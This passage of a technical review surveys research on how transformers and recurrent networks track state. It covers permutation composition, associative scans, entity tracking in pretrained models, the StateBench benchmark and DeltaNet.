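| 1 | 321 (85%), 132 (11%) | 96% | 123 (93%), 321 (7%) | 7% |
| 2 | 213 (66%), 123 (34%) | 66% | 321 (75%), 312 (25%) | 75% |
| 3 | 213 (94%), 312 (4%) | 96% | 123 (50%), 213 (46%) | 48% |
| 4 | 213 (71%), 321 (29%) | 99% | 123 (66%), 213 (34%) | 34% |

These documents contain no information about how to multiply permutations. The topic model treats 213 and 321 as arbitrary words, and the rotation 231 makes up less than 1% of the tokens in either set. Token order does not matter either, because a network can predict the next token from how often each permutation has occurred so far, which indicates the likely mix of topics. Counting tokens regardless of order is close to computing parity, so this training might seem more likely to produce PAA models.

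As a control, Li and colleagues trained other models on documents in which all six permutations were equally likely at every position. This left the proportions of AA and PAA models unchanged. In such documents, the best prediction is always one in six for each permutation, so earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. Exposure to the six tokens or additional training alone is therefore not enough to change the proportions. The effect seems to depend on learning to use the context.

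The balance of odd and even permutations does not explain which mechanism a model learns. Odd permutations make up about 89% of the tokens in the first set and 41% in the second, yet both sets led to the AA.

Alternatively, topic training may change the input vectors. Permutations that occur in the same topics provide similar evidence about a document, so a network may give them similar vectors. In the second set, the main pairs are 321 with 312 and 123 with 213, and each pair has one odd and one even permutation. More similar vectors within these pairs could weaken the parity signal, which would favour the AA if the two-layer theory also applies here. But in the first set, topics 1 and 4 mainly group odd permutations together, which should have the opposite effect.

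A third explanation fits both sets better. To recognize a topic, a network has to distinguish between permutations of the same parity. In the first set, topics 1 and 3 are both 96% odd, but 321 dominates one and 213 the other. Attention heads trained on these documents would learn to collect information about individual permutations, while a parity head can treat all odd ones alike. This might make it easier for the network to keep whole permutations when it starts the S3 task. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not cover how the network goes from counting tokens to multiplying them in order.

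Documents with one topic for the three odd permutations and another for the three even ones would provide such a test. If all the permutations within a topic were equally common, parity would be the only useful information in the context. If the models then became PAA models, that would support the idea that the kind of information collected matters. If they still became AA models, learning to use any kind of context might be enough to produce them. Researchers could also copy only the input vectors, or only the attention weights, from a topic-trained network into a fresh one to find out which part causes the effect.

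In their published abstract, Li and colleagues write that the preliminary tasks "encourage or suppress the heuristics". For topic models, suppression is an inference from the outcome. Evidence that topic-trained networks learn parity on its own more slowly than fresh networks would strengthen this inference, but they do not report that comparison.

Topic documents are also an imperfect substitute for ordinary text. They turn both GPT-2 and Pythia models into AA models, while pretraining on text appears to do so only in Pythia. Fully explaining the topic-model result would therefore not tell us why text has so little effect on the mechanism in GPT-2.

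## Other solutions, and what pretrained language models do

Li and colleagues found only two mechanisms, but they trained their networks on sequences of 100 actions with the correct state as the target at every position. With shorter sequences or sparser targets, transformers sometimes learn other solutions and sometimes fail to learn the task at all.

### One action per layer

A network that multiplies one more action into the product at each layer computes $s_l$ in layer $l$. With twelve layers, it would get the first 13 of the 100 states right and have to guess the other 87. Pythia's parallel layout needs two layers for each multiplication, so it would get only the first 7 right. Even the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, would get fewer than half of the states right. Multiplying more actions per layer doesn't help much. To cover 100 actions in twelve layers, each layer would have to add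 eight or nine, and a lookup table for nine permutations in S5 has more than $10^{18}$ entries.

The set-up of the central study therefore partly explains why step-by-step composition never appeared in it. Transformers with a layer for every action might still multiply the permutations in order.

A 2026 forum experiment, whose deletion tests were described earlier, used eight-layer transformers trained on products of up to six elements of D3, which is the same group as S3. Each input lists the elements with an operator symbol between them and ends with a symbol that asks for the product. Model A was trained with a loss on the answer alone until it was 100% accurate, then with a loss on every token. Model B had the loss on every token from the start.

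To see when each intermediate state appears, the experimenter applied the network's output step to the vectors after every layer, a method called the logit lens. In model A, the six successive states appear at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. This roughly matches step-by-step composition, in which each state should appear at least one layer after the state it depends on. But the second state is barely readable at layer 1, with a probability of 26% compared with 17% for guessing, and the fourth and fifth states both appear at layer 4. The experimenter suspects that the fifth step uses a larger lookup table and that the others are sequential.

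The deletion tests are consistent with this, since model A was the network that failed when the experimenter zeroed the states at the last layer where a step-by-step method needs them. But model A partly recovered from that deletion for one early state, so it must have computed part of its answer another way.

In model B the answer begins to emerge at layer 3, too early for a chain of six steps, and no intermediate state rises above chance. The experimenter concludes that networks trained this way memorize all $6^6=46{,}656$ products. The model could instead be using a scan, which multiplies six elements in three rounds. The experimenter could easily have missed a scan with the logit lens, having looked only for states, which are products that begin with the first element. A textbook scan gets the final answer from $a_0a_1$, $a_2a_3$ and $a_4a_5$, and only the first of these is a state.

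The D3 experiment and the central study by Li and colleagues both use a loss on every token, but their targets differ. In the D3 experiment, the target after each element is the next symbol in the input. Because the next element is random, predicting it teaches the network nothing about products. In the central study, the target is the state itself. The D3 result therefore doesn't show that targets at every position discourage step-by-step composition. The looped S5 network of Zhang, Hu and colleagues also learned from running products, and it computed one more state with each loop.

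Looping a single layer may matter more than the choice of loss. In the D3 experiment, transformers that did this learned the sequential method much more easily than ordinary ones, but again only when the loss was on the answer alone. The sequential method suits a repeated layer because every step does the same thing, fetching the state from one position back and multiplying. A scan doubles the distance it looks back each round, so a repeated layer would also have to track which round it is in.

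Ordinary transformers were harder to train. The experimenter weighted products in the training data by the square of their length, and the result still depended on the random seed. The post doesn't include the number of successful runs, so it shows that an ordinary transformer can learn a mostly sequential method but not how often it does. The training data also included short products, which may be why a loss on the answer alone worked here, while He and colleagues' networks learned nothing from final answers to sequences of fixed length.

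### Constant-depth shortcuts for solvable groups

The models in the central study had too few layers to compose permutations step by step, but enough to compute the signed sum for S3. Liu and colleagues prove that similar constant-depth shortcuts exist for every solvable system. Their network handles the system's commutative pieces in order, using the results from earlier pieces to handle each later one.

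Their networks have to grow wider as sequences get longer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* removes this condition for an idealized transformer whose heads divide their attention equally among the best-matching positions. Its numbers have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. To add numbers modulo a prime $p$, the network counts how often each value from 0 to $p-1$ has occurred so far. It then reduces each count modulo $p$, multiplies it by its value and adds the results:

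$$S_i=\sum_{r=1}^{p-1} r\,(c_r \bmod p)\;\bmod p,$$

where $c_r$ is the number of times that $r$ has occurred up to position $i$. Each commutative piece takes eight layers, so S3 takes 16, and the same weights work at every length. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, the solvable groups are also the only ones for which such a transformer exists.

The open question about training that Marchetti and colleagues raise includes why the S3 models used a scan anyway. The closest work they cite is on modular addition, where a network can use the Chinese remainder theorem to split the problem into additions with smaller moduli. Modular addition is easier because these parts are independent, while in S3 the rotations depend on the parities.

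Networks may also learn a scan because they have enough layers for its seven rounds. Longer sequences and fewer layers would make a scan harder to fit. With five layers, a scan that joins two stretches at a time covers 32 actions, and one that joins three covers 243. If a five-layer network with wide enough feedforward blocks solved S3 at 1,000 actions, it would almost certainly be using something like the shortcut.

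### How language models track objects in a text

All these networks learned an algebra task from scratch or through fine-tuning. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026) studied pretrained language models without fine-tuning them, using short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the boxes' contents, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on code.

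They first tested whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of every box. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last word, "the", to find the box that holds each object. For objects mentioned in the text, accuracy stayed below 30%, where guessing gives about 12%. Other probes, which only had to tell whether an object was in the queried box, reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%. So at the last word, the vector encodes the contents of the queried box and little about the other six.

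Probes for that box's earlier contents did best at around the same layers as probes for its final contents, though they did less well. If the model worked through the changes to the box one at a time, from layer to layer, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel at the last word, only after the question appears.

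They contrast this with the central study, in which networks combine permutations through the layers. The probe results are evidence against step-by-step tracking, but they can't rule out a scan, because the last position in a scan never holds an earlier state and probes for earlier states would fail there too. Testing for a scan would require probing for the combined effect of a stretch of instructions, such as "the apple ends up in Box 1, wherever it was before".

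The bigger difference is that the box task does not need a scan. Every instruction names the object it moves, so an object is wherever its latest mention puts it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* classifies these updates as assignments by value and proves that one layer of its idealized transformer can handle them by fetching the most recent assignment. An instruction like "Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" is harder because its effect on an object depends on where the object already is. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects explains the difference. Ordinary wording alone probably doesn't explain it, since the Pythia models that learned S3 from sentences still showed a scan-like patching pattern.

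CodeLlama's method of looking up an added object has several steps, which Tang and colleagues traced by patching attention heads:

- In early layers, heads at the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1" collect the position of the watch in the text.
- In the middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to the earlier mention of the same number and pick up that position.
- Other heads pass the position on to the last word.
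- In later layers, heads at the last word use it to fetch "watch".

Removal works differently, and less well. The model marks a removed object with a signal that makes it a less likely answer. When Tang and colleagues erased this signal from the object's vector in an early layer, the model listed the object again. Erasing it from the box number's vector had no effect. The signal is therefore attached to the object rather than to its pairing with a box, so removing an object from one box suppresses it in every box.

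This predicts specific mistakes. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object when tested on 300 texts of each kind.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3, then a question about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, one pill is removed, then a question about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and put into Box 0, then a question about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

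The last row is the most relevant to a scan. Combining "remove the peach" with "put the peach into Box 0" in the right order leaves the peach in Box 0. CodeLlama usually left it out, so it does not compose these instructions correctly. The larger model keeps the order in this case, though it still makes the first mistake about half the time. Erasing the removal signal repaired 66% of CodeLlama's mistakes in the first case but only 24% in the last, which suggests that the order of operations is a separate problem.

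The study is good evidence that language models look things up when a lookup is enough. Li and colleagues left open whether the models use anything like the AA on texts that require composition, and the box task can't settle it.

### Why transformers fail on code traces and StateBench

Program code contains more of the harder updates, since a line such as `a, b = b, a` moves values without naming them. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the word problem of S5 into Python session transcripts. Each command rearranges the values of five variables, and occasional print commands show part of the current state. The models learn by predicting the next token, as language models normally do.

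The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell as values were printed less often. When each command could be any permutation, the model did not learn the task. An 18-layer transformer with random starting weights also failed, although its training began with 8 commands and values printed after each one, and worked up to 64 commands with values printed after every eighth.

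*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a similar result on its benchmark, StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, each variable keeps its first value. The next level allows new values, and the one after that allows updates such as `x = x + 5`. The hardest mixes new values with swaps. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, did not fully learn the hardest level even at those lengths.

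Both results seem to conflict with the near-perfect accuracy of Li and colleagues' twelve-layer models on S5. The training conditions differ in several ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Siems and colleagues | StateBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest training sequence | 100 actions | 64 commands | 256 assignments |
| Rounds a two-way scan needs | 7 | 6 | at most 8 |
| What training reveals | the whole state after every action | part of the state, after every eighth command in the last stage | the final values |
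| Result for transformers | accurate to about 100 actions | not learned | not fully learned |

Length and depth do not explain the failure on Python sessions, because the sessions are shorter than the sequences in the central study and the network has more layers. By the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to A5, 64 actions need about 13 layers and 256 need about 23, so depth could be part of the problem at the upper end of StateBench. However, its longest sequences contain fewer than 256 swaps, because each swap takes three assignments with a temporary variable.

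Supervision is the more likely cause. Li and colleagues trained their networks on 900,000 sequences of 100 states each for 20 passes, which provided 1.8 billion complete states as targets. The Python experiment had four stages, each with 15,000 sessions of eight reveals, for a total of 480,000 reveals in one pass. Each reveal gives only part of the state, and most of the other tokens describe random commands, which can't be predicted.

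The spacing of the targets matters as well as their number. If the first reveal comes after eight commands, a scan that so far covers only two or four actions gives almost no benefit. The early stages of the Python training provide short products, but apparently too few. Gaps in the written products had a similar effect on the chain-of-thought networks of He and colleagues.

One test of this explanation would be to train the 18-layer transformer on the same sessions with the full state as a target after every command. Another would be to train the central study's Pythia models with a target only at every eighth position. Either experiment would change the supervision without changing length or depth.

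Permutations are also an extreme case of a more general difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures the sensitivity of a sequence, which is the share of steps where changing a value could affect the final result. The median is 0.08 when assignments only supply new values, because later assignments overwrite most of the earlier ones. It is 0.75 on the hardest level, and models did worse on more sensitive sequences. The sensitivity of a product of permutations is always 1, since no later action can cancel a change. Programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, are mostly near one end of the scale or the other. Some ordinary code is therefore about as sensitive as a product in S5, while other code requires tracking little more than the latest assignment.

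Pretrained models do no better on the hardest level. Olmo-3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, scored at chance at every length when choosing the final state from five options. Four commercial models released in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their accuracy fell to chance when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so their scores don't show what they can compute in a single pass or whether they use a scan.

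### Deeper trees or recurrence?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these findings about how to improve state tracking. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li argues against forcing models to reason one step at a time as people do. She suggests "perhaps we should cater to the approaches they naturally use". This could mean giving a model more layers when it answers a question, instead of more written reasoning, so that it can build deeper trees.

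Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind argue for recurrence in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. They argue that if each state depends on the previous one, a transformer has to compute each new state in a higher layer, so it eventually runs out of layers. Repeating the layers only postpones this. They want models that pass information from deep layers back to shallow ones, or along the sequence within a layer, so that the state at one token is available at the start of the next. They acknowledge that transformers can learn associative scans, but count these among the "clever strategies" for avoiding the problem. They also note that proving that such solutions exist doesn't show that training finds them.

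The limit on depth is mild for permutations, since 20 rounds of a scan would be enough for a million actions. Li's proposal therefore looks reasonable for such tasks, if training produces a scan that can use the extra layers. An ordinary transformer learns separate weights for each layer, so adding layers at test time would require repeating existing ones in some way.

Permutations suit a scan unusually well. A scan has to store what a sequence of actions would do from any starting state, while a recurrent network stores only the current state. In a group these take up the same space, because a permutation of five objects can describe either an arrangement or a rearrangement. In general, a scan can need much more space. The state of twenty light switches takes 20 bits, but an arbitrary rule for changing them has to specify the result for each of about a million configurations. Unless the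 rules have a simple structure that is preserved when they are combined, the products in a scan become too large to handle, however many layers the network has.

A scan also produces its result only in a late layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* gives the example of a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. If a model works out only in its sixth layer that this is a river bank, its first five layers cannot use this when they process the next words. One model, when then asked whether the bank had a cash machine, replied that it very likely did. The delay does no harm in the permutation task, because the meaning of an action never depends on the current state.

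The experiments on code support recurrence more directly. Siems and colleagues trained DeltaNet, a recurrent network, on the same Python sessions that defeated the transformer. It learned the task with all five random seeds and continued to work on sessions longer than those in training. At each token, a DeltaNet head multiplies its stored state by the matrix

$$A=I-\beta\,kk^{\top},$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1. With $\beta=2$ the matrix is a reflection, and if $k$ points along the difference between two coordinates, it swaps them. The version that succeeded allows $\beta$ to be as large as 2. A version that limits it to 1, which rules out reflections, failed. In the successful network, one head out of 144 had values of $\beta$ consistently close to 2, and restricting that head was the only change to a single head in its layer that damaged the answers. Gradient descent had found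 a step-by-step method that needs one head and no tree.

DeltaNet also weakens one argument for recurrence. Mozer and his colleagues hold that full state tracking requires a model that can't be trained in parallel along the sequence. DeltaNet can be trained in parallel because its updates are linear, and related networks can in theory solve the word problem of every finite group. Their claim may still hold when the state is uncertain. Siems and colleagues describe a program that swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. Each print reveals where both values are, but in the natural linear representation the weight for the unprinted value halves every time, falling to about $10^{-30}$ after a hundred repetitions. A nonlinear network could rescale the weights after each print.

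Recurrent models also need suitable training. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, learned the hardest level of StateBench when trained directly on the benchmark, and the version that allows reflections remained accurate up to about ten times the training length. But Olmo-3-Hybrid, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model that combines such layers with attention, scored at chance on that level at every length.
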